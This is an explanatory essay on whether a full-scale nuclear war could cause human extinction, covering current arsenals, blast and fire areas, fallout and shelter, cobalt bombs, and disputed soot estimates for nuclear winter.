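# Could nuclear war cause human extinction, and do exaggerated fears of it make nuclear weapons more likely to be used?

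## What does it mean to say that nuclear war could end humanity?

A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from splitting heavy atomic nuclei (fission) or from using a fission explosion to fuse light ones, as a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, does. The United States dropped fission bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Nine countries now have about 12,000 nuclear weapons in total. In a full-scale nuclear war, the United States, Russia and possibly others would fire a large part of their arsenals. Scientists, politicians and campaigners have warned since the early Cold War that such a war could end humanity.

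People use "end humanity" to describe outcomes that differ greatly in how bad they are and in what it would take to cause them.

### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Mass death means the war and its after-effects kill a very large number of people, perhaps most of those alive. The collapse of civilisation means governments, industry, trade and large-scale farming stop working across most of the world, and survivors cannot soon restore them. Extinction means the death of every human being.

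A nuclear war could cause mass death or the collapse of civilisation without causing human extinction. It could kill hundreds of millions of people in North America, Europe and Asia while states in the southern hemisphere kept functioning, though their people would be poorer and hungrier. If civilisation collapsed, a billion people could still be alive. Even a war that killed 99% of the world's population would leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany.

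The British philosopher Derek Parfit built an argument on that last 1% in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Carl Shulman quoted it in a 2012 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, since that war accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and, if humanity survives, those years may turn out to be a tiny fraction of its history. Eighty million survivors could have descendants who rebuild, whereas extinction would prevent all future generations from existing.

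This claim is about how bad extinction would be, and has no bearing on how likely it is. Someone could accept it and still put the chance of extinction at one in a million. Someone could also reject it, perhaps because they think that people who never come to exist lose nothing, and still expect a nuclear war to kill everyone. Parfit did make an empirical claim when he wrote of destroying mankind "as we now can", but he did not argue for it there. Shulman complained that philosophers had discussed the ethics at length while hardly anyone had asked how probable the 100% war was.

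If Parfit is right, though, it matters a lot whether the chance of extinction is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Unfortunately, the evidence is weakest for probabilities this small. Luke Oman, a climate scientist whom Shulman interviewed for the post, said he had no good sense of how wide the gap is between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. A collapse of civilization from which survivors never recovered complicates the comparison further, because it would share much of what Parfit thought so bad about extinction, even with millions of people alive.

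### How many weapons there are

Governments keep the sizes of their arsenals secret, so the public figures are estimates. The most widely used come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated count for the Federation of American Scientists that now gives figures for the start of 2026.

| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
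|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 0 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | about 4,012 | about 9,745 | about 12,187 |

Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational bombers and other aircraft. The military stockpile also includes warheads in storage that the armed forces could still use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling. (The entries in the deployed column add up to twelve fewer than its stated total, which matches the twelve Indian warheads that the tally lists as neither deployed nor stored.) Russia and the United States own about 86% of the total.

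The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the same totals, but this is not an independent check because the same two analysts lead both counts. In *World nuclear forces*, part of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) add that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia's stockpile held about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than the analysts' figure, which gives some idea of the margin of error. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated about 600 warheads for China in July, slightly below the 620 in the table, although they describe the arsenal as growing.

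The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. Most of the fall since then happened in the 1990s, and it continues only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number that armed forces could use has begun to rise again, and SIPRI estimates that it grew by roughly 130 during 2025. Claims about extinction from the 1980s therefore refer to an arsenal nearly six times as large as today's.

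Countries also might not use all their warheads in a war. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, the committee judged that a country was more likely to fire about half of its arsenal than all of it. It noted that some earlier analysts had assumed a country would fire its whole arsenal. The committee's scenario for a large war between major powers involves 2,000 warheads.

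### What has happened to the limits

From 2011 until February 2026, the New START treaty capped part of the two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Strategic weapons are the long-range ones that each country can use to strike the other's homeland. The treaty also limited each side to 700 deployed launchers (missiles and heavy bombers) and 800 launchers in total, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The deployed figures in the table exceed 1,550 because Kristensen and colleagues count every weapon at a bomber base, while the treaty's data did not.

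New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972. The previous September, President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's central limits informally for another year. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the United States had not formally answered by the deadline, and six days later Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Each side's restraint now depends on what it believes the other is doing. SIPRI's analysts have also lost a source of data, because the treaty had required both governments to declare their deployed forces.

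Diplomacy since then has produced little. On 19 November 2026, presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but it set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball wrote in the same organisation's editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), that Trump had turned down Putin's offer and that no arms negotiations with Russia or China were under way. A similar dialogue among five nuclear powers has run since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

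The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could nearly double their deployed forces if they loaded their missiles and bombers to the maximum, but it considers this highly unlikely. A more realistic American increase would add 400 to 500 warheads to submarines over many months. Those warheads would come out of storage, so the number ready to fire would rise, but the world total would initially stay the same.

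### Yield, height of burst and choice of target

The number of warheads is a poor measure of destructive power without their yield, the energy each releases when it explodes. Yield is usually measured in kilotons. One kiloton is equal to a thousand tonnes of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. The most common warhead on American submarine missiles, the W76-1, yields about 90 kilotons, and the heavier W88 about 455. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, guesses that the average across all arsenals is near 100 kilotons.

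The area a nuclear blast wrecks grows with roughly the two-thirds power of the bomb's yield, because the blast spreads in three dimensions while a city is mostly flat. A bomb with ten times the yield therefore wrecks less than five times the area. This is one reason why dividing the world's total megatons by its population, as popular accounts sometimes do, gives a meaningless figure.

The height of the explosion also affects the reach of the blast and the amount of fallout. In an airburst, the weapon explodes high enough that the fireball does not touch the ground, which spreads the pressure wave over the widest area and leaves little radioactive material nearby. In a ground burst, the weapon explodes at or near the surface, pulverises soil and buildings, and carries the debris up into the mushroom cloud. The debris returns to the ground as radioactive particles, called fallout. The National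 Academies committee describes highly radioactive local fallout within 24 hours, followed by longer-lasting worldwide fallout of finer particles.

Planners choose the height of a nuclear explosion to suit the target. Counterforce targeting aims at the enemy's military forces, such as missile silos, submarine bases, airfields and command posts. Countervalue targeting aims at cities and industry. Silos are hardened against blast, so planners use ground bursts to destroy them. These produce heavy fallout downwind. Planners favour airbursts against cities. These produce much less local fallout but can ignite a lot of flammable material. The two kinds of targeting overlap because many ports, airfields and headquarters are in or beside cities. War plans are secret. Ladish has spoken to American officials who work on them, and could report only that, as far as outsiders know, the plans include cities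 in some circumstances but not others.

### Three ways a war might kill everyone

The immediate effects of a nuclear detonation are blast, heat, and initial radiation, which reach kilometres from the explosion. Fallout can be dangerous for perhaps hundreds of kilometres downwind. Extinction would require everyone to die, including people in New Zealand and southern Argentina. There is no obvious way for either the immediate effects or fallout to kill people there unless someone attacks those places too.

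Climate change followed by famine is different because it could kill people however far they are from the war. If burning cities produced firestorms that carried enough soot into the stratosphere, the soot could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests worldwide, which is known as nuclear winter. Ladish considers this the only remotely plausible way existing weapons could cause extinction. It is also the hardest to assess. The National Academies committee traced the steps from detonations to fires, smoke, climate, crops and society, and noted that uncertainty accumulates at each one. The committee did no modelling of its own and its remit excluded fallout, so its study does not estimate the combined effect of the three.

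### Two answers, and a second question

Steven Starr, a senior scientist at the campaigning group Physicians for Social Responsibility, calls nuclear arsenals "a self-destruct mechanism for the human race" in *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, an essay on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. He suggests that leaders may not want the public to understand this. Ladish, by contrast, writes that "even a full scale nuclear exchange is unlikely (<1%) to cause human extinction."

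Starr and Ladish disagree less than they seem to. Starr predicts that nuclear winter would starve *most* humans and large animals, in a mass extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He calls it "debatable" whether it would kill all humans, and thinks the debate is beside the point. Ladish accepts that most people would probably starve in the severest published climate scenario. They disagree about how likely that scenario is, and about whether the last remaining people would survive. Ladish's figure is also a personal judgement, and he warns that nobody had described nuclear winter until the 1980s, so there may be other effects that nobody has thought of yet. On Parfit's view of what is at stake, even a chance just under 1% would be alarming.

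Leaders' beliefs about whether nuclear war could end humanity may matter as much as the truth. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon was planning new guidance with more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes, and that the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, spoke of giving the president "credible, rational nuclear options". Such options make sense only to someone who thinks a nuclear war can stop short of catastrophe. A leader convinced that any nuclear war would end humanity has the strongest possible reason never to start one, even without the nuclear taboo, the norm against using the weapons first. But that conviction could also make the leader's threat to retaliate hard to believe, and an opponent who doubts the threat may take risks that endanger everyone.

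## Could blast, fire and fallout kill everyone?

Physicists know how large an area a warhead of a given yield wrecks, and Ladish used this to estimate the total area that nuclear blasts could destroy. He chose deliberately large numbers, assuming 14,000 warheads of one megaton each, about ten times his own guess at the average yield. A one-megaton explosion creates a pressure wave of at least 5 pounds per square inch (psi), enough to knock down most houses, over about 155 square kilometres. He assumed it would kill everyone in that area. Multiplying 14,000 by 155 gives 2.17 million square kilometres, about a fifth of the 10.2 million that he took to be the world's urban area.

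That comparison uses the wrong figure for the Earth's land area. Ladish took 2% of 510 million square kilometres, which is the area of the Earth's whole surface, including the oceans. Land covers about 149 million square kilometres, and 2% of that is only 3 million. His hypothetical arsenal could therefore flatten over 70% of the world's urban land, which leaves a much smaller margin than he thought.

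Realistic yields restore most of the margin. By the two-thirds power rule, a 100-kiloton warhead wrecks 155 × 0.1^(2/3), or about 33 square kilometres.

| Calculation | Warheads | Yield of each | Area wrecked by each (sq km) | Total area (sq km) | Share of world's land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish's original | 14,000 | 1,000 kt | 155 | 2.17 million | 1.5% |
| Every warhead today, at Ladish's average yield | about 12,200 | 100 kt | 33 | about 400,000 | 0.3% |
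| Naval Gazing | 4,000 | 455 kt | 89 | about 355,000 | 0.2% |

The last row comes from *Nuclear weapons are not as destructive as you think* (2022), a post on the military history blog Naval Gazing. The post counts only deployed warheads and treats them all as W88s, one of the larger American types. The total area is about the size of Germany. The post compares it with Montana, Bangladesh and Greece, but only Montana is close to that size. The average yield is uncertain, and if it were 300 kilotons, the total in the middle row would roughly double.

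Heat and fire reach further than the 5 psi line. The blog's author estimates that a W88 would rarely cause even first-degree burns, the mildest kind, more than 8.5 miles away. If everyone within that distance died, which is far too pessimistic, 4,000 warheads would kill everyone across 2.4 million square kilometres, or 1.6% of the world's land. Fires could spread further, but not across oceans.

But the share of land wrecked understates the danger, because people are concentrated in small areas. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, a common density in large cities, the 400,000 square kilometres in the middle row would hold two billion people. To kill that many, the nuclear powers would have to spread all their warheads over the world's most densely populated districts, including those in neutral countries. No warhead could fail, be aimed at a missile silo or hit an area that another had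 already wrecked. Even then, about six billion people would be outside the wrecked areas.

### Direct deaths, and whether planners aim at people

Published estimates for particular wars are much lower. *Plan A* (Glaser, 2022), from Princeton Science and Global Security, simulates a war between the United States and Russia in which conventional fighting escalates until both sides attack cities. It puts the immediate toll at 34.1 million dead and 57.4 million injured, not counting deaths from fallout. Glaser, who co-directs the Princeton group, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that the simulation was not meant as a forecast.

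The American war plan of 1962 would have killed many more. According to *335 Million Dead* (2019), an all-out attack would have devastated 295 Soviet cities and killed about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people. The article gives a total of 335 million dead within 72 hours across the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, but its figures for the separate countries add up to nearer 220 million. They put casualties at 16% of China's population, which was then about 660 million, and at 4 million in eastern Europe. Neither total includes Americans killed in retaliation. The world's population was about 3.1 billion at the time.

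The death toll depends heavily on whether planners target people. Naval Gazing argues that they do not, and that most people, even in large cities, would survive the initial attack. On this view, Russia would care about New York mainly as a port for sending armies to Europe, so it would aim at the docks in New Jersey and Brooklyn rather than at Manhattan.

Some of the blog's readers disagreed. One argued that a country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying empty silos, so it might aim at people instead. With 1,550 warheads, it could aim ten at each of about 150 cities. The blog's author conceded that North Korea, which has too few weapons to cripple the American economy, probably relies on threatening to destroy cities.

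The historical evidence also counts against the blog's assumption. The 1962 plan would have left only five Soviet cities of 50,000 or more people unscathed. The planners may have been aiming at factories and headquarters in the other cities, but the effect on the inhabitants would have been much the same. In Plan A, the attacks on cities cause 85.3 million of the 91.5 million deaths and injuries. An argument that rules out extinction should therefore assume the deadliest targeting.

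*Radioactive Fallout* (Shapiro, Harvey and Peterson, 1986) summarises a 1982 study in which Harvey modelled 1,000 one-megaton ground bursts on about 1,000 US population centres. He did not consider the attack realistic, but chose it to find out how much evacuation and shelter would help. He estimated that it would kill 160 million people, about 70% of the US population, including 16 million from fallout. Some 70 million Americans would survive.

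### Early and delayed fallout

Fallout can kill people whom the blast and fire don't reach. Shapiro and colleagues calculate that after a ground burst, particles with a radius of more than about 5 to 10 micrometres are heavy enough to land within 24 hours. This early fallout carries roughly half the explosion's radioactivity. The rest is on much finer particles and becomes delayed fallout. Rain and snow wash these particles out of the lower atmosphere within about a month, but those that reach the stratosphere can stay up for years.

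An attacker cannot get both the widest blast and the most fallout from the same warhead, because the widest blast requires an airburst, which produces almost no early fallout. Naval Gazing calculates that exploding a W88 at ground level instead cuts the radius of its 5 psi zone from 3.3 miles to 2.1, and the wrecked area by about 60%.

Fallout is most dangerous at the start because the most intensely radioactive substances decay fastest. As a rule of thumb for the first six months, the dose rate falls tenfold each time the number of hours since the explosion increases sevenfold. Suppose the rate is 1,000 rads per hour one hour after the explosion. (A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. About 450 rads over a short period kills roughly half the people who receive it, though published estimates range from 220 to 600.) The rate then falls as follows:

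- after 7 hours, 100 rads per hour
- after 49 hours, or two days, 10 rads per hour
- after 343 hours, or just over two weeks, 1 rad per hour

One rad per hour is still dangerous. A person who left shelter at that point and lived outdoors would absorb another 100 rads in less than a week. A sudden dose of that size is enough to make people ill. Survivors in the worst areas would have to limit their time outside or move somewhere cleaner.

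### What shelter does

The rule of thumb approximates a curve in which the dose rate is proportional to *t*^(−1.2), where *t* is the number of hours since the explosion. By this curve, someone in the example above who stayed in the open for the first two weeks would receive about 3,400 rads, which is enough to kill anyone. Nearly 80% of that dose would come in the first two days.

Shapiro and colleagues estimate that a basement divides the dose by 10 to 20. Someone who stayed in one for the full two weeks would absorb between 170 and 340 rads, which many people would survive. A purpose-built shelter that divided the dose by 100 would reduce it to 34 rads. Ladish thinks people could make a fallout shelter in a day or two with a shovel and some boards.

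Shelter also greatly reduces the area in which fallout kills. A one-megaton bomb that got all its energy from fission would expose about 1,300 square kilometres to at least 450 rads in the first 48 hours. For people in basements that cut the dose tenfold, that area shrinks to about 130 square kilometres.

### Could fallout cover the world?

Ladish calculated that a one-megaton ground burst would create a zone of about 8,000 square kilometres with more than 100 rads per hour, so the zones from 14,000 such bombs would total 112 million square kilometres. That is three-quarters of the Earth's land area, though Ladish compared it with a mistaken figure for land. He accepted that such an attack might in principle cover every settlement, but argued that in practice uneven fallout would spare some places.

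The sum overstates the lethal area anyway, because fallout maps usually give the dose rate as it would be one hour after the explosion, even for places that the fallout reaches much later. Naval Gazing gives the example of a place 140 miles downwind of a W88 ground burst, with a nominal rate of 100 rads per hour. The fallout takes nine hours to arrive and has lost most of its radioactivity by then. A person who took no precautions would receive about 250 rads in total, and would probably fall ill but survive.

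Shapiro and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the dose people would actually receive. For a one-megaton ground burst that gets half its energy from fission, as most large weapons do, they estimate that 720 square kilometres would receive at least 450 rads in 48 hours. For 14,000 such bursts, the total would be 10 million square kilometres, or 7% of the world's land. Overlapping plumes could increase this. In Harvey's model of the attack on American cities, they tripled the area that a simpler method predicted. Tripling the world figure would bring it to about 20%.

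Shapiro and colleagues also modelled a more plausible war that began with attacks on missile silos and ended with attacks on industry. In that war, lethal early fallout covered about 7% of the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, though the area could be several times larger or smaller.

Little early fallout would reach countries far from the fighting, such as New Zealand. Australia is less safe because it hosts American military facilities that an enemy might attack.

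Little delayed fallout reaches the southern hemisphere, because most of it comes down in the north and what crosses the equator decays on the way. For a war of 5,000 to 6,000 megatons, which is more than all of today's weapons could produce, Shapiro and colleagues estimated an average outdoor dose over fifty years of about 15 rads in the northern hemisphere and 0.5 in the southern. Smoke that disturbed the atmosphere would raise the southern dose only to about 1 rad. Shapiro and colleagues expected delayed fallout to increase cancers and genetic mutations by 1 or 2%.

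### Reactors and spent fuel

Nuclear power stations contain far more long-lived radioactive material than bombs do. A warhead would have to break through about a metre of reinforced concrete and a thick steel vessel to scatter a reactor's core. Spent fuel is easier to scatter because it usually sits in ponds without that protection.

In the first two days after a one-megaton bomb hit a nuclear reactor, the bomb's own fallout would be more dangerous than the material released from the reactor. Shapiro and colleagues estimated that attacks on nuclear power stations would add less than 10% to the total American radiation dose over that period. The reactor's share of the danger would grow later, because the bomb's fallout decays much faster than the reactor's fuel. A single reactor and its spent-fuel pond can hold more strontium-90, which gets into food, than a 1,000-megaton attack would create.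 Shapiro and colleagues also cite a calculation that a year after attacks on 100 gigawatts of nuclear power, about 60% of American grain-growing capacity would be on land above the permitted level of strontium-90. That limit is a peacetime safety standard, and exceeding it would not make the food quickly lethal.

Ladish thinks the nuclear fuel would travel several hundred kilometres at most. Shapiro and colleagues made the harsher assumption that warheads vaporised everything in 100 reactors, 100 spent-fuel stores and a reprocessing plant, and that half of the material spread around the world. The fifty-year dose from delayed fallout then roughly tripled, to 95 rads in the worst-affected band of latitude. Doses in the Southern Hemisphere were about 30 times smaller than those in the Northern Hemisphere.

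The world now has nearly four times as much nuclear capacity as in that scenario. Scaling up the dose to match gives about 280 rads over fifty years in the worst band, or slightly more per year, on average, than the annual limit for American radiation workers. The true figure could be higher, because much more spent fuel has accumulated since 1986, contaminated food would add to the dose, and some places would receive up to ten times the average. This would be a serious long-term health problem in the north. The scaled dose in the south is less than 10 rads over fifty years.

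### Cobalt bombs

A salted bomb is a nuclear weapon with an added material that becomes intensely radioactive when it absorbs neutrons from the explosion. Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped develop the first atomic bombs, described the idea in *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), a radio discussion among four scientists. He imagined a radioactive element that lasted about five years and slowly settled over the whole Earth as dust. He calculated that 50 tons of neutrons, from about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be enough to kill everyone. Cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years, fits his description. Its radiation lasts too long for people to wait out in shelters, but it decays fast enough to be very dangerous.

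Szilard was warning against building such a weapon. He asked who would want to kill everybody on Earth, and answered that a country losing a war might threaten to. He doubted that the Americans would dare to keep advancing if Russia said it would detonate its bombs unless they stopped.

*Cobalt-60 Bombs*, an article from the US Atomic Energy Commission in the journal *Health Physics*, can be used to check Szilard's numbers. One megaton of cobalt bombs exploded in the air might add a total of 0.17 roentgens (here, about the same as rads) in the worst-affected part of the northern hemisphere. At that rate, 450 rads would take about 2,650 megatons. But people would receive the dose over years, giving the body time to repair some of the damage, and weathering and shielding could reduce the dose by up to a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would raise the requirement to about 26,000 megatons,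 and killing everyone in the southern hemisphere would take more. Szilard's 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would release at least 10,000 megatons, so the two calculations are roughly compatible. Both require several times the yield of all the nuclear weapons that exist today.

A state that wanted to do this would not need missiles. In the LessWrong discussion *How large is the fallout area of the biggest cobalt bomb we can build?*, one commenter argues that a single stationary device of about 10,000 megatons would throw its cobalt high enough to come down all over the world. The device would need many thousands of tons of cobalt. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb of that yield in 1954, without cobalt, but the United States never built it.

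There is no firm evidence that any country has built a cobalt bomb. Britain put cobalt pellets in a small test device in Australia in 1957 to help measure its yield, judged the experiment a failure and did not repeat it. Ladish argues that enough radiological weapons to cover the Earth would cost as much as the largest existing arsenals and would serve no military purpose. Cobalt is also a poor weapon for winning a war. An hour after an explosion, ordinary fission products give off about 15,000 times as much gamma radiation as the cobalt from a bomb of equal size. The cobalt gives off more only after about six months, when it would be contaminating land that the attacker might want, and possibly the attacker's own country.

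Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-powered torpedo, may be the nearest thing to an exception. A design document leaked in 2015 described a warhead of many tens of megatons that would leave wide coastal areas unusable for a long time, and a Russian government newspaper speculated that it would contain cobalt. Ladish cites a claimed yield of 100 megatons. A cobalt bomb with that yield, exploded in the air, would add at most 17 rads across the worst-affected latitudes, based on the Atomic Energy Commission's figure. An underwater explosion would leave more of the contamination near the target, where it could make a stretch of coast uninhabitable.

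## How much smoke would burning cities send into the stratosphere?

Smoke from burning cities could harm people in places that blast and fallout would never reach, but only if it rose high enough. Rain and snow soon wash smoke, like fine fallout, out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The National Academies committee describes this layer as 7 to 8 km deep at the poles and 16 to 18 km deep at the equator. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere above it can stay up for years.

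Soot, or black carbon, is the part of smoke that matters most. Because it is dark, it absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. Researchers' estimates of how much soot a full-scale nuclear war would send into the stratosphere range from less than 1 teragram (Tg), which is a million tonnes, to about 180 Tg.

The committee explained the spread using a formula that Seiler and Crutzen published in 1980 for burning vegetation. It multiplies the area burned, the weight of fuel per square metre, the share of that fuel that burns, and the weight of soot that each kilogram of burning fuel gives off. Two more factors turn this into an estimate for nuclear winter: the number of warheads that hit cities and the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

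Soot estimates are calculated by multiplying several factors, so modest disagreements about each factor produce a very large disagreement about the result. *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an analyst who raises four factors by 50% each. None of the changes looks unreasonable, but together they raise the soot estimate about fivefold, because 1.5^4 is about 5.

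### How many warheads would hit cities?

Cities contain much more fuel than the land around missile silos, so the number of warheads that explode over them has a large effect on the total. The National Academies committee drew up four scenarios:

| Scenario | Warheads | In or near cities | Yields in or near cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (United States and Russia) | 2,000 | 400 | 280 of 100 kt, 120 of 500 kt |
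| Moderate (United States and China) | 400 | 180 | 40 of 100 kt, 120 of 500 kt, 20 of 1,000 kt |
| Regional (India and Pakistan) | 150 | 20 | 20 of 20 kt |
| Single warhead, to show resolve | 1 | 0 | none |

In the large scenario, Russia and the United States use 500 shorter-range weapons in a regional war and then fire 1,500 strategic ones, about half of those they have deployed. The committee took that fraction from a 1985 study, where the reasoning was that enemy attacks and defences would destroy some warheads, others would fail, and each side would hold some back. The committee also expected countries to escalate in steps and perhaps stop before the last step.

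Most of the warheads in these scenarios hit military targets outside cities. The 180 Tg figure comes from *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (2008), in which Toon, Robock and Turco assumed that 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each would explode over cities, eleven times as many as in the committee's large scenario. In the best-known studies of a war between India and Pakistan, 100 bombs hit cities, compared with 20 in the committee's scenario.

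The committee's figures for cities could be too low because it assumed that each side would prioritize targeting the other's weapons, which makes less sense for a country retaliating against empty silos. The committee accepted that the number of detonations could be more than double its figures, or less than half. It gave no probabilities and did not say how much soot or cooling each scenario would produce. A classified first phase of the study had examined computer models of the emissions, but the public report reviews only unclassified research. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) notes that the committee mostly avoided saying which studies were more credible.

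### What 400 warheads could produce

The committee's figures and those in the disputed studies allow a rough estimate of what the 400 warheads used on cities in the large scenario might do.

The fire at Hiroshima burned about 11.4 square kilometres. If the burned area grows in proportion to yield, a 100-kiloton warhead would burn 76 square kilometres and a 500-kiloton warhead 380. If it grows with the two-thirds power of yield, as the area of blast damage does, the areas would be 40 and 118 square kilometres.

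A 1991 survey cited by the National Academies committee estimated that American cities contain an average of 14 to 21 kilograms of burnable material per square metre. Other estimates range from under 10 kilograms in some residential areas to more than 600 in the densest city centres.

A firestorm burns nearly everything that can burn, but in other fires much of the fuel survives, and rubble can protect what lies under it.

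Toon and colleagues used a figure of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of material burned. Measurements of burning buildings average 7.7 grams, and forests give off only about half a gram. Burning oil gives off far more, between 39 and 53 grams in measurements of the fires on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

Toon and colleagues assumed that 80% of the smoke would reach the stratosphere. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got about 6% in its simulations.

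| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (sq km) | 25,000 | 67,000 | 2.7 |
| Fuel (kg per sq m) | 14 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Share burned | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Soot (g per kg burned) | 7.7 | 20 | 2.6 |
| Share reaching the stratosphere | 6% | 80% | 13 |
| Soot in the stratosphere (Tg) | 0.08 | 22.5 | about 280 |

The same 400 explosions could therefore put 0.08 Tg or 22.5 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, depending on which column is used. Only one factor differs more than threefold between the columns. Even the high estimate is far below 180 Tg, which would require many more warheads on cities or much more fuel. Assuming 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, a common figure for city centres, would raise the high estimate to 107 Tg, but city centres cover only a small part of the area that would burn.

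### From 1983 to the 150 Tg standard

The first nuclear winter paper, published in 1983, is known as TTAPS after its authors, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan. They imagined a war between the United States and the Soviet Union in which about a fifth of the targets were in urban or industrial areas. In their main case, fires produced 225 Tg of smoke, including about 70 Tg of soot.

Suburbs produced about half of this smoke. TTAPS assumed that 230,000 square kilometres of built-up land outside city centres would burn, more than three times the area in the high column above. City centres had far more fuel per square metre but accounted for only 12,000 square kilometres, and they contributed 14 Tg of smoke. Most of the smoke stayed in the troposphere, and only about 3.5 Tg of soot from cities went straight into the stratosphere.

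These numbers reflect the arsenals of the time. A few years later, the international scientific study SCOPE treated a war with more than 12,000 warheads and 6,000 megatons as plausible. Fighting that war today would take roughly every warhead that exists.

Toon and Robock revived the subject in 2007 by studying a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs over the other's cities. They estimated the fuel from population density, using about 11 tonnes for each person in the developed world as a baseline, and took the burned area from Hiroshima. This gave 6.25 Tg of soot, or 5 Tg after they assumed that rain would remove a fifth on the way up. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007) found that sunlight would heat this soot and lift it high into the stratosphere. The result depends on nearly every bomb starting an intense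 fire and on rain removing so little soot.

Most climate modellers now use a figure of 150 Tg of smoke for a war between the United States and Russia, according to Cheung, Kushner and colleagues' *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (2025). They trace the uncertainty to a 1990 paper by Turco and colleagues, who gave a range of 20 to 290 Tg for a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. The middle of that range is about 150 Tg. Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Winter* (2022) criticises the figure for hardly changing although the arsenals have shrunk.

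Newer work has not tested the soot estimates either. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (August 2026) assumes 5 Tg and 150 Tg of soot and calculates the effects. Many papers that report severe effects share these estimates, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the estimates are right. Cheung and colleagues modeled 12 to 24 Tg because researchers had paid so little attention to amounts between 5 and 150 Tg.

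### The Los Alamos challenge

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from the same war between India and Pakistan. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then put the resulting soot into a climate model. In the worst case, the fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but most of it stayed below 12 km, where weather soon removed it. In a more realistic run in which buildings collapsed into rubble, about 0.2 Tg rose above that height. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

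The team also ran its climate model with 5 Tg of soot in the upper troposphere and got similar cooling to the earlier papers. This suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about how much soot would get that high, rather than how it would affect the climate. Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, traces their opposite conclusions to how they treat the source of the soot and the kind of fire a bomb would start.

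The Los Alamos study assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot, which greatly exaggerates the amount of soot. This is equivalent to 1,000 grams per kilogram, fifty times the rate that Toon and colleagues used. The National Academies committee thought that the effect on the climate would have been negligible if the study had used measured rates.

Robock and colleagues published a comment with four objections, which the Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019):

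- **Too little fuel.** The simulated target was a suburb of Atlanta with a country club in it, while Indian and Pakistani cities are much denser. The Los Alamos team responded by running new simulations with more fuel.
- **Too much wind.** Strong winds prevent firestorms. The team answered that its wind speed, 2.4 metres per second, was below the accepted limit of 3.6.
- **No heat from clouds.** When water vapour in a smoke plume condenses, it releases heat that pushes the plume higher. The simulations left this out, and the team agreed that it needed more research.
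- **Too short.** The simulations covered only 40 minutes of fire. The team argued that most of the soot capable of reaching the upper atmosphere comes from this early period.

The team also conceded that its original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

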